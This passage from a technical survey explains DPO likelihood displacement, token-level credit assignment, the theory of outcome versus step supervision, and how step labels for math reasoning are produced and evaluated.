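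But Razin and colleagues found displacement with single-token responses as well. They used DPO to train three models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the responses were single words. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the probability shifted harmlessly to variants such as "yes".

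This seems to contradict a theorem of Yuan and colleagues, which says that training on single-token pairs works as intended. That theorem holds the model's internal representation of the prompt fixed and trains only the last layer. Razin and colleagues let the representation change as well, and it shifts in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, where W⁺ and W⁻ are the vectors the model uses to score the preferred and rejected tokens. Any other token gains in proportion to how well its vector aligns with that direction.

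An invented example shows how "Yes" can benefit when training favors "No" over "Never". Let the first coordinate of each vector measure negativity and the second plainness, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (1.5, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, 1). The inner product with this direction is 0.5 for "No" and 1.5 for "Yes", so the score of "Yes" rises three times as much as the score of "No". This happens because "Never" is more negative than "No", so subtracting it gives a direction that points away from negativity.

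### How much displacement matters

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues propose a similarity measure called the CHES score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖², which has the same form as the condition above. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with each set chosen at one of five score levels. The preferred responses gained probability at low scores, but lost more probability as the score increased.

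Earlier work had attributed displacement to the number of edits separating the two responses, but that number did not predict displacement in the same test. So two responses can be similar in the way that matters for displacement without sharing much wording. The result doesn't rule out minimal pairs as a cause, since a general collection like UltraFeedback probably contains very few of them.

In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO training meant to make two models refuse unsafe prompts made them comply more often. The training pairs came from the models' own responses, with refusals preferred to compliance, but for more than 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and rejected responses were refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

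However, displacement is often harmless. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models despite it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue in *From r to Q* that some decline is to be expected. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on the preferred responses first and then use it as the reference. The implicit reward, averaged over responses drawn from the reference model, equals −β times a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the reference. That average starts at zero and can't rise above it. This explains a mild decline, but hardly a drop from 0.85 to 0.01. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped the earlier fine-tuning.

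### DPO-Positive and other remedies

The best-known remedy is DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the motive was that DPO can lose accuracy on pairs separated by only a few edits. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives the loss as

−log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) − λ · max(0, log (π_ref(y⁺|x) / π(y⁺|x))) ] )

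While the penalty is active, it multiplies the coefficient of the preferred response by 1 + λ. In the example above, λ = 0.5 turns the preferred response's drop of 1.4 into a gain of 0.6, while the rejected response still falls by 0.9. With λ = 1, the preferred response gains 2.6, but the rejected one also gains 1.8. A stronger penalty can therefore keep the preferred response from becoming less likely, but it can also make the rejected one more likely.

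The penalty also keeps shared openings from canceling exactly. Steps 1 to 3 of the pencil responses would get a coefficient of (1 + λ)βc from one response and −βc from the other, a net upward push of λβc. DPO-Positive therefore gives correct early steps some credit, but it would also credit a shared opening that contained a mistake.

In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with DPO-Positive on pairs that differ in only a few tokens. Their models extract labelled records from text, and a rejected record typically has one wrong label or link. On the main labels in a clinical dataset, DPO-Positive beat DPO for all six models, but by only 0.05 to 1.5 points of F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100. Four of the six models were still worse after DPO-Positive than before preference training. The paper's own method adds ordinary supervised training on tokens in the preferred response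 to which the model gives a low probability, and it beat DPO by 1.6 to 10.5 points. The supervised training may account for some of that gain independently of its effect on displacement.

Another option is to choose better training pairs. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their safety data with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than adding a supervised term to the loss did, but it discarded 95% of the labels. Developers who want minimal pairs for their precision also can't simply filter out similar pairs, because minimal pairs are similar by design. The same problem arises in training on stepwise edits, where DPO can fail.

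### Reading token values out of DPO

Although each DPO update uses one coefficient for a whole response, the trained model can still distinguish between tokens. Its implicit reward is a sum with one term per token:

r̂_t = β log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Rafailov and colleagues show that in a perfectly trained model this term equals the token's own reward plus the change in V, the future reward expected from that point on. In the pencil problem, suppose the model receives a reward of 1 at the end for answering 14, and V is 0.9 just before the mistaken "8" and 0.05 just after it. Then r̂ is −0.85 for "8" and about zero for "24 × 3 = 72", which leaves the chance of success about the same.

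Training could thus assign blame to the right token even though every update spreads it evenly, because the model has to fit all the pairs in the data at once. Responses containing "24 × 3 = 72" are often preferred, whereas those containing "8 dollars off" rarely are. Still, the theorem shows only that DPO can represent such values, and how close it comes to them depends on the data.

There is little direct evidence. In one study, researchers took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The token scores of a DPO-trained model picked out both errors. The researchers present this as a qualitative example and call for larger studies. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) cites later work in which the same type of score gave undue importance to punctuation and line breaks.

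### Weighting tokens without token labels

If these scores are at least partly right, developers can use them to train again with uneven weights. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, first train a model with ordinary DPO and calculate r̂_t for every token in the data. They then start again from the original model and multiply each token's term in the loss by a weight:

preferred response: 1 + α r̂_t

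rejected response: 1 − α r̂_t

With α = 0.5, a mistaken "8" scoring −0.5 in the rejected response gets a weight of 1.25, while a good token scoring +0.1 in the same response gets 0.95, so it takes slightly less blame. Shared openings no longer cancel here either, because each shared token has a net weight of 2αr̂_t, and training pushes it in whichever direction the first DPO model favoured.

With one of two reward models supplying the labels, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 41.7% to 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general requests, and from 30.4% to 34.3% on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues also tried taking token scores from a much weaker DPO model, which had a 34.8% win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The final win rate on that test fell only slightly, from 43.9% to 42.8%. They interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the exact weights matter little.

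Zhao and colleagues provide some support for the second reading. Calculating token weights early in training and then freezing them gave an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 42.3%, hardly better than ordinary DPO. Updating the weights throughout training raised it to 47.2%. Which tokens had the largest scores changed considerably during training, so early scores are a poor guide to later ones. The improvement did not extend to MT-Bench, another chat test, where the updated weights lowered the model's average rating from 8.0 to 7.4 out of 10.

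Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, take their weights from a reward model and apply them to GRPO. A reward model gives a response one score, but it is a neural network, so one can also calculate how that score would respond to a small change at each position. For each token they compute d_t, which is positive if making the token more likely should raise the score and negative if it should lower it. In a response with T tokens and advantage A, token t receives

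A_t = A · T · softmax_t(A d_t / τ)

The softmax turns the values into positive shares that sum to 1, and τ controls how unequal the shares are. The average of A_t is still A, so the method only redistributes the credit or blame.

The flawed pencil response had an advantage of −1.73. If we reduce it to three tokens, "72", "8" and "37", with invented d_t values of 0.5, −1 and 0, and set τ = 1, the tokens' advantages become −0.31, −4.15 and −0.74, whereas plain GRPO would give each token −1.73. Most of the blame falls on the "8", but the correct "72" still receives a little because the method never reverses the sign of the advantage.

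On a lightly fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, token weighting reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 49.6%, against 37.4% for GRPO with the same reward model. On the version already trained to follow instructions, the gain was under one point, smaller than the variation between runs. To test whether the position of the weights mattered, Hu and colleagues shuffled them among the tokens of each response when training the base model. The win rate fell to 32.6%, below plain GRPO, which indicates that uneven weights helped only when they were on the right tokens.

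### Where the weights get their information

No annotator marked individual tokens in any of these experiments, so information about which tokens deserve credit or blame must come from elsewhere. Some of it comes from comparing many whole responses, as when "8 dollars off" appears more often in rejected responses than in preferred ones. Some presumably comes from arithmetic the model learned in pretraining.

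*TGDPO* calculates its weights from the same pairs and starting model as ordinary DPO. The weights contain no new judgements, so any gain must come from using the existing ones differently. Hu and colleagues' comparison with GRPO is slightly less controlled, because their method gets more information per response. Both methods use the same frozen reward model, but GRPO receives only the model's score for each response, while theirs also receives the model's sensitivity at every token. This extra information still comes from a model trained to judge complete responses.

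If a reward model has learned to score headings highly, token weights taken from its gradients will give credit to headings. A token's weight also depends partly on the convention used to calculate it, because comparisons of complete responses cannot determine how reward is divided among steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this about their own scores and defend their convention on practical grounds. All three papers report scores on chat tests as their main results, and nobody knows the correct weights for those tests. Mathematical solutions in which a person has marked the first error would allow a more direct check of whether the heaviest blame falls on the mistake.

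## When whole-response labels are enough in theory

Token weights can come from many whole-response labels without anyone marking a token, so perhaps enough whole-response labels could replace step labels altogether. Four theoretical works from 2025 and 2026 give different answers about how much extra data this would take, from a modest amount to an exponential amount that no realistic labelling effort could supply. The answers differ because the theorems make different assumptions about the data and about what the learner can see, so they do not contradict each other. In practice, the amount needed depends on which assumptions suit a language model.

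### Coverage

Suppose a developer has labelled responses from an old model and wants to know how well a new model would do. The old responses help only if they resemble what the new model writes, a property known as coverage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, use two measures of it. Trajectory coverage compares complete responses:

C_traj = the largest value, over all responses, of P_new(response) / P_old(response)

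State-action coverage compares single steps:

C_sa = the largest value, over all states and steps, of P_new(reaching the state and taking the step) / P_old(reaching the state and taking the step)

A state is whatever matters about the work so far, such as "45 dollars before the discount", and an action is the next step. High values of C_sa and C_traj mean poor coverage. C_sa is never larger than C_traj, because a step's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that contain it, and C_sa can be exponentially smaller.

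For example, suppose there are two equally good wordings for each of the six pencil steps. The old model picks between them at random, and the new one always uses the first. If wording doesn't affect the state, the new model takes each step at most twice as often as the old one, so C_sa is 2. The old model writes the new model's complete response with probability 1/2⁶, so C_traj is 64. With 100 steps, C_sa would still be 2, but C_traj would be about 10³⁰.

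### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia's team studies offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of responses. Each response is labeled with its total reward, the sum of step rewards that the learner never sees. On half the data, their method uses least squares to pick the candidate reward function whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half. Any algorithm that normally learns from step labels can then train on that half.

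Jia and colleagues prove that good coverage of single steps is enough for this to work. With H steps per response and N labelled responses, the fitted rewards predict the new model's average total reward with an error of at most

constant × H^(3/2) × √( C_sa · log(|R| / δ) / N )

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Four times as many responses halve the bound. If responses become twice as long and C_sa stays the same, keeping the bound where it was takes eight times as many. That is expensive, but far from exponential.

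The result is surprising because wrong step rewards can still add up to the right totals. If the reward for step 4 is too high by 1 and the reward for step 5 is too low by 1, the errors cancel in a response that contains both steps, but a new model's response that contained only one of them would get the wrong total.

The proof relies on different responses passing through the same state. Suppose many solutions reach "45 dollars before the discount" by different routes and continue from there in different ways. If the totals are right for nearly all combinations of route and continuation, the error built up before that state must be nearly the same for every route, and the error after it must nearly cancel it. So a new combination of these routes and continuations also has nearly the right total. This argument could fail at states that the old model rarely visited, but C_sa limits how often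 the new model visits them.

Individual fitted step rewards can still be wrong. An error that is the same for every route into a state only moves reward between steps, as the function Φ of Skalse and colleagues does. The method can therefore train a good model even when its step rewards are a poor guide to where the mistakes are.

### Pairwise labels and DPO

The same approach works for pairwise labels if they follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the error bound has an extra factor of V · e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. Raising V from 1 to 2 makes the bound about 15 times larger, so getting back to the original bound takes about 220 times as many comparisons. The bound grows so quickly with V because nearly everyone prefers a much better response, however large the gap, which is also the basis of Whitfill and Slocum's objection to choice frequencies.

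Jia's team also prove a bound of this form for DPO. Their bound depends on state-action coverage, whereas earlier analyses depended on trajectory coverage, and this change could be an exponential improvement.

For language models, though, the improvement mostly disappears. DPO usually treats each token as an action and the whole text so far as the state. Two different wordings then never lead to the same state, and by the last step the state contains the complete response. In the example with two wordings, C_sa rises from 2 to 64. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that their DPO bound is more useful in areas such as robotics, where different routes lead to the same state. Their theorem therefore does not prove that whole-response labels are enough for language models. The case for these labels would be much stronger if the learner could map differently worded solutions that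 had reached the same point to the same state.

### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

Monte Carlo step labels are another source of step rewards. If only the final answer earns a reward, such a label estimates the step's Q-value, the chance of success when a chosen rollout model takes over after it. The advantage of a step is its Q-value minus the chance of success before the step. (GRPO's advantage, by contrast, compares complete responses within a group.)

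Jia and colleagues prove that advantages computed with any rollout model, even a poor one, can serve as step rewards without changing which behaviour is best. A step's advantage is the change it makes in that model's chance of success, so the advantages along a response add up to its final reward minus the chance of success at the start. That starting chance doesn't depend on the model being trained, so maximising the total advantage also maximises the reward.

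Q-values have no such guarantee. In the paper's counterexample, a learner chooses route b or c, then one of two endings. The endings of b are worth 1 and 0, and those of c are worth 2/3 and 1/2. The rollout model always picks the worse ending, so b has a Q-value of 0 and c has a Q-value of 1/2.

| Route, followed by its better ending | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
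| b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that maximises the sum of Q-values takes route c and loses a third of the available reward. Adding up Q-values would also encourage padding. If a partial solution has a 90% chance of success, the useless line "72 pencils is six dozen" adds another 0.9 to the sum, even though its advantage is about zero.

This guarantee covers the best possible behaviour but not how quickly training finds it. If the rollout model never succeeds from any partial solution, every advantage before the last step is zero, and the step rewards add no information beyond the outcome label.

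### When the learner collects its own data

In online learning, the model writes new responses during training and receives labels for them, as in GRPO. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces coverage with coverability, which measures how well the best single set of data could cover every model under consideration. If coverability is C and the models are simple enough, a learner with only total rewards can get within ε of the best average reward after about C · H³ / ε² responses. A similar bound holds for pairwise labels. So when C is small, online learning doesn't need exponentially many labels either.

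But the learner has to explore, and fitting the rewards first and planning afterwards can prevent this. One example has two steps and two candidate explanations of the rewards:

| Explanation | Step 1 | Step 2, option A | Step 2, option B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False rewards | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

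A learner that has tried only option B always sees a total of 0.39, which fits both explanations. If it settles on the false one, it expects option A to be worse, never tries it, and never discovers its mistake. The method of Chen and colleagues chooses its reward estimates and its plan together, favouring explanations that fit the data and allow the highest total reward, so it would try option A.

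When coverability is large, step rewards can have an exponential advantage over totals. The proof uses a two-step problem about arrows of length 1 in d dimensions. One arrow on a long list is the hidden target v, and the learner picks an arrow a from the list. The inner product a·v is 1 if a is the target and at most 2/3 otherwise. The average rewards are

step 1: (1 + a·v + bonus) / 3

step 2: (1 − a·v) / 3

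where the bonus is a·v − 2/3 if that is positive and zero otherwise. The second reward tells the learner how close its guess was, as in a game of hot and cold. With step rewards, about d² guesses are enough. In the total, however, the two a·v terms cancel and leave 2/3 plus a third of the bonus. Every wrong arrow has the same total, 2/3, and only the target gets more, 7/9. The learner has to go through the list, which can contain about 1.5^(d/2) arrows. For d = 100, that is roughly 640 million, while d² is 10,000.

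This is consistent with the general bound, because no single dataset can cover 640 million separate choices well. The exact cancellation is contrived, and there is no obvious reason for correct steps in a mathematical solution to cancel each other's rewards. But something similar can happen on a hard problem when nearly every attempt fails. The outcome labels are then nearly all "incorrect", while step labels could show that one attempt was right for four steps and another for none.

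### How the signal from an early step fades

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) asks how far from the final answer a step can be while outcome labels still reveal whether it was right. Later steps can introduce new mistakes or repair an earlier one, so an early step's effect on the outcome weakens. Emadi measures the difference between the case where the step is right and the case where it is wrong with the chi-squared divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence is Δ² just after the step, and each later step multiplies it by at most η, a number between 0 and 1. After k more steps it is at most η^k · Δ², so telling the two cases apart takes on the order of 1 / (η^k · Δ²) outcome labels.

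Suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each step has probability p of switching it to the other state. Then η = (1 − 2p)². If p is 2.5%, η is about 0.9. If later steps never switch the state, η is 1 and the signal doesn't fade.

With n outcome labels, the furthest step that a learner can evaluate, which Emadi calls the critical horizon, is about

ln(n · Δ²) / ln(1/η)

steps before the end. With one million labels and Δ² = 0.1, the numerator is ln(100,000), or 11.5. If η is 0.9, the denominator is 0.105 and the horizon is about 110 steps. If η is 0.7, the denominator is 0.357 and the horizon is about 32 steps. Doubling the number of labels adds only 6.6 steps in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

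In a simulation with η = 0.7 and 1,000 outcomes for each case, a simple test was right 89% of the time one step before the end. Its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, about 23 steps before the end, compared with the formula's limit of 26. The simulation used artificial chains, so it supports the mathematics but doesn't show what η is for real reasoning. Emadi argues that a high sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, tends to lower η.

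The limit is less of a problem for training than it sounds, because outcome labels stop providing useful information about an early step when that step hardly affects the outcome. At the critical horizon in the million-label example, the divergence has fallen to about one in a million. If the model succeeds about half the time, getting the early step right changes its chance of success by only 0.05 percentage points. Whether the step is correct matters more to a developer who cares about sound reasoning as well as right answers, or who expects the later steps to change.

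Emadi's bound also applies to tests that use the outcome labels alone, and a learner that reads the responses can do better. Suppose it can tell "9 dollars off" from "8 dollars off" without knowing which is right. It can learn from the outcomes which kind of final state succeeds, and from the unlabelled texts how often a solution switches from one kind to the other, then combine the two to work backwards to the early step. If 100 steps follow and each switches the state 2.5% of the time, outcomes alone would require roughly 285,000 labels with Δ² = 0.1. A thousand responses contain 100,000 transitions between steps, which is plenty to establish that switches are rare. This only works if the learner can recognise the same state in different responses, a condition that the theorem of Jia's team also requires.

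### More rollouts or intermediate checks

Sampling more rollouts from each prompt does little to extend the critical horizon. If the outcomes of W rollouts have correlation ρ, Emadi shows that they are worth

W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, 100 rollouts are worth 4.8 independent ones, and no number is worth more than 5. In an experiment on GSM8K, the correlation was about 0.49, and 16 rollouts were worth 2.2. Even a fivefold increase in independent data extends the horizon by only 15 steps when η is 0.9, and by less than 5 when η is 0.7.

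The limit of 1/ρ applies when 16 rollouts are used to learn about problems in general. The correlation on GSM8K presumably arises because some problems are easier than others, so rollouts on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. But if a fixed model samples its rollouts independently from the same prompt, their outcomes are independent given that prompt, so 16 rollouts still count as 16 for estimating the chance of success from one particular step.

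An intermediate check helps more, because the signal from a step then only has to last until the next check. In the flawed pencil response, a check after step 3 would find no mistake, so the wrong final answer would have to come from an error in the last three steps. Emadi proves that even spacing is best if every step weakens the signal equally. With the million labels of the earlier example, a 300-step solution needs at least two checks if η is 0.9 and at least nine if η is 0.7. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checks, the worst-case error was 0.41 with even spacing and 0.69 to 0.77 with three other arrangements.

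If some steps weaken the signal more than others, the best rule is to start at the beginning and place each check as late as the number of labels allows. This puts more checks where the signal fades fastest. Labelling every step is therefore unnecessary for this purpose, but the number of checks still has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the solution.

How a developer combines the checks matters too. If each of 100 steps is independently right 99% of the time, an average solution has 99 correct steps, but only 37% of solutions are correct throughout. A reward that adds up step scores gives nearly full marks to solutions that fail. Among 50 GSM8K solutions, Emadi found eight with an average step score of at least 0.8 and a wrong final answer. Six of the eight had perfect step scores because the automatic check covered calculations and missed errors in how the solution set up the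 problem.

### A ratio of n to ln n

Guo (2026), in the University of Hong Kong doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, considers a different task: learning a verifier that judges whether a solution reaches the right answer. The learner trains on labelled solutions of n steps each. Under Guo's theorem, learning from outcome labels takes roughly n / ln n times as many examples as learning from step labels, which is about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

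The argument uses n models that give each final answer equally often but are each weak at a different step. Step labels show directly which step is weak, while a learner with outcome labels has to search for it. The ratio therefore depends on chain non-redundancy, the condition that there are models that give each final answer equally often but differ in their intermediate steps. For example, two models might both answer 14 to the pencil problem nine times in ten and 13 otherwise, but one makes its mistakes on the discount and the other on the last subtraction. If no such models exist, Guo finds that step labels save at most a constant factor.

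Solutions to problems from the MATH set averaged 14.3 steps. At that length, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for mistakes in the step labels. The measured ratio was 4.8 ± 0.3. This is reasonable agreement, but a measurement at one average length can't confirm the formula, because a ratio of n/3 would have fitted just as well.

The proof is also open to doubt. For T examples, n steps and models of complexity d, the theorem gives an upper bound of d · n · ln(T/n) / T on the error with step labels and a lower bound of d · n · ln(T) / T on the error with outcome labels. With 20 steps and 10,000 examples, the outcome-label bound is only about 1.5 times the step-label bound, so the two bounds do not imply a ratio of 6.7. Guo accepts that the bounds are useless at practical sizes, since d could be around a billion for an 8-billion-parameter model. The ratio is best treated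 as a rough estimate with some experimental support.

Even if the 6.7-fold reduction is right, it applies to examples rather than individual labels. A 20-step solution needs 20 step labels, so 6.7 times fewer examples still means about three times as many labels. Step labels would save money if labelling every step of a solution cost less than 6.7 times as much as labelling its outcome. That may well be the case when an expert has to read the solution to judge the outcome, but it is unlikely when a program compares the final answer with a key.

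### The assumptions side by side

| Result | Data | Coverage | What the learner uses | Condition on the steps | Extra data needed with whole-response labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | offline | good for single steps | states, steps and total rewards or preferences | none on redundancy, but responses must share states for a large gain | at most a power of H |
| Chen and colleagues, general method | online | one set of data could cover all models | states, steps and total rewards or preferences | none on redundancy | at most a power of H |
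| Chen and colleagues, hidden arrow | online | very poor, with exponentially many choices | states, steps and total rewards | step rewards contain information that cancels in the total | exponential in d |
| Emadi | fixed set of responses | can worsen exponentially with length | outcome labels alone | later steps weaken the signal from earlier ones | exponential in the distance to the end |
| Guo | fixed set of examples | no coverage condition | solutions and their labels | steps must not be redundant | about n / ln n |

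Coverage largely explains the apparent conflict between the offline theorem and signal decay. If the old model makes a mistake at 5% of steps and never repairs one, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 0.6% of the time. A flawless new model therefore reaches a correct state at step 100 about 170 times as often. For this reason, Emadi describes the setting as outside the range of the offline theorem.

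Guo's ratio of 6.7 is well within the offline bound. For one algorithm, Jia's team found that learning from total rewards could take up to H³ times as much data as learning from step rewards, where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps, H³ is 8,000.

### How well the assumptions fit a pretrained model

Coverage depends heavily on how often the model already succeeds. Suppose a model solves a problem 25% of the time, and training eliminates its incorrect responses while keeping the correct ones in the same relative proportions. The trained model writes each correct response four times as often, so even C_traj is only 4. The complete response can also count as a single step, which makes H equal to 1. Outcome labels should therefore work well on problems the model sometimes solves. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, C_traj is a million, and step labels can help much more.

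Treating every token as a separate state is probably too pessimistic for a pretrained model. The model presumably represents "9 dollars off" and "a discount of $9" in similar ways, so it can apply what it learns from one wording to the other. This resembles the shared states in the offline theorem, but none of the four works proves that a neural network's internal representations meet the theorem's conditions.

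Pretraining also narrows the explanations that a learner has to consider. The offline bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions, and the theorem treats them all alike at the start. In effect, a model that can already calculate percentages starts with a much shorter list of candidates.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why training on outcomes might develop this ability. It considers models that write out their thinking before they judge an outcome. That thinking must contain a minimum amount of information about which steps are correct. The minimum is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, minus the uncertainty that remains because the final judgement can be wrong, minus the uncertainty that would remain even if every step were correctly labelled. If half of the solutions are right,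 the model judges solutions with 90% accuracy, and the step labels fully determine the outcome, the thinking must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

However, those 0.53 bits need not identify the wrong step. If a solution succeeds exactly when all its steps are correct, learning that it failed gives information about the steps, but only that at least one is wrong. The bound also becomes weak or vacuous when the model can guess the outcome without reasoning, or when the correctness of the steps barely predicts the outcome.

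The text of a response also gives information about its steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares learning from final answers alone with learning from the full chain of thought. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for sufficiently simple classes of models, seeing the chain removes any dependence on its length. In these theories, the learner imitates the chain as a demonstration, and nobody labels the learner's own steps. But a response whose outcome is labeled "correct" is close to such a demonstration, because it shows the learner every line of a solution that reached the right answer. It is a poor demonstration when the right answer follows from faulty reasoning, as Zheng and colleagues often found on Olympiad-level problems.

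A pretrained model's ability to judge steps also has gaps, which are likely to match its own mistakes. If a model calculates 20% of 45 as 8, it will probably accept step 4 in the flawed response and attribute the error to another step. An outcome label still indicates that the response contains an error, but it may take many varied percentage problems before the faulty rule becomes the best explanation. A single step label from someone who can do the calculation would identify the error directly.

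## How step labels are made and how they go wrong

Anyone who can work out 20% of 45 can find the mistake in the flawed pencil response, but finding one in an Olympiad solution takes an expert. A reward model may also need hundreds of thousands of labelled solutions. Developers get step labels from four main sources, which differ in cost and in their typical errors.

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost | Typical mistakes |
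|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | a solution and usually the correct answer | a label on each step, or the position of the first error | expert time | disagreement about where a hard solution goes wrong |
| Judge models | a problem and a solution with numbered steps | the position of the first error, often with an explanation | one model response per solution | passing faulty steps |
| Monte Carlo rollouts | a partial solution and the correct answer | the share of rollouts that succeed | many rollouts per step | failing correct steps on hard problems, passing errors that the model can repair |
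| Outcome training | complete solutions marked right or wrong | a score or written verdict for each step | training a model | predicting the outcome without locating the error |

### Human annotators

For PRM800K, Lightman's team at OpenAI asked people to label solutions that one model based on GPT-4 had written for about 12,000 problems from the MATH set. In the first phase, labellers judged several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if every option was bad. The team found this cumbersome because many options were repetitive and labellers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. In the second phase, labellers saw one complete solution at a time and stopped at the first step they labelled negative.

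In each of the second phase's ten rounds, the team picked solutions that the current process reward model scored highly but that reached a wrong answer, then retrained the model on the new labels. Each solution therefore contained at least one error that the model had missed. In a simulation with a large reward model in place of the labellers, a similar selection rule made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. Selecting solutions this way also makes the dataset unrepresentative, as only 13% of second-phase solutions end in a correct answer, compared with 85% in the first phase.

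Labellers knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards a particular method. To join the second phase, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. Each round then included 10 to 20 check questions, and the team removed labellers whose quality slipped too far. A negative label doesn't always indicate a mistake. The instructions require calculations to be easy to verify, so a correct leap that is hard to check is labelled negative.

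While building ProcessBench, which has 3,400 solutions, Zheng and colleagues measured how often labellers agreed with each other rather than with the researchers. Three experts looked for the first error in each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions that stayed in the benchmark.

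| Problem set | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement is lower on faulty solutions partly because the experts must choose the same step, not just agree that there is an error. The experts had doctoral-level training, and the researchers gave them reference solutions because annotators hesitated without them. The table also overstates their agreement, because it omits the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three of the five experts agreed. If that rate held for faulty Omni-MATH solutions, the first three experts agreed on only about a third of them. The omitted solutions are probably among the hardest to judge, so a model's ProcessBench score may overstate its accuracy on model-written solutions in general.

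Experts take a long time to label steps in solutions to hard problems. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) reports over 500 hours of work to label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent competition problems. That is about 2.5 hours per solution, or 16 minutes per step, including three rounds of review. At that rate, 800,000 labels would take one person more than 100 years of full-time work.

A cheaper option is to insert errors into correct solutions, so that their positions are already known. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes a test called PRMBench, for which a language model wrote the errors and people checked them. But Pandit and colleagues warn that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally.

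### Stronger models as judges

A judge model receives the problem and the numbered steps of a solution. In the ProcessBench prompt, it must label the first step that contains an error. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a prompt in which the judge must read from the beginning, stop at the first error, quote it and explain it. Developers can also ask the judge for a verdict on every step and treat the first step it marks wrong as the first error.

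ProcessBench combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of faulty solutions for which the judge picks exactly the right step, and b the share of sound solutions that it passes. The score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A judge that passes everything has b = 100% but a = 0, so it scores zero.

In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 out of 100 on ProcessBench, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9. In 2026, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reported 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct and 79.3 for Claude-4.7-Opus. The 2026 paper lists the same o1-mini scores as the 2024 one, so it probably copied them. The newer models may have been tested with different prompts and amounts of reasoning, so their lower scores don't show that judges have become worse since o1-mini. ProcessBench may also contain wrong labels, as its creators acknowledge, which would limit any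 judge's score.

Hard2Verify is harder than ProcessBench. Its solutions come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and most of its problems require a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5 scored 69.7 at finding the first error, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 39.3. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, dropped from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 58.0 to 2.5. Weak judges failed mainly because they marked almost every step correct. For example, one judge accepted a solution that claimed an equality held everywhere but proved it only at a single point.

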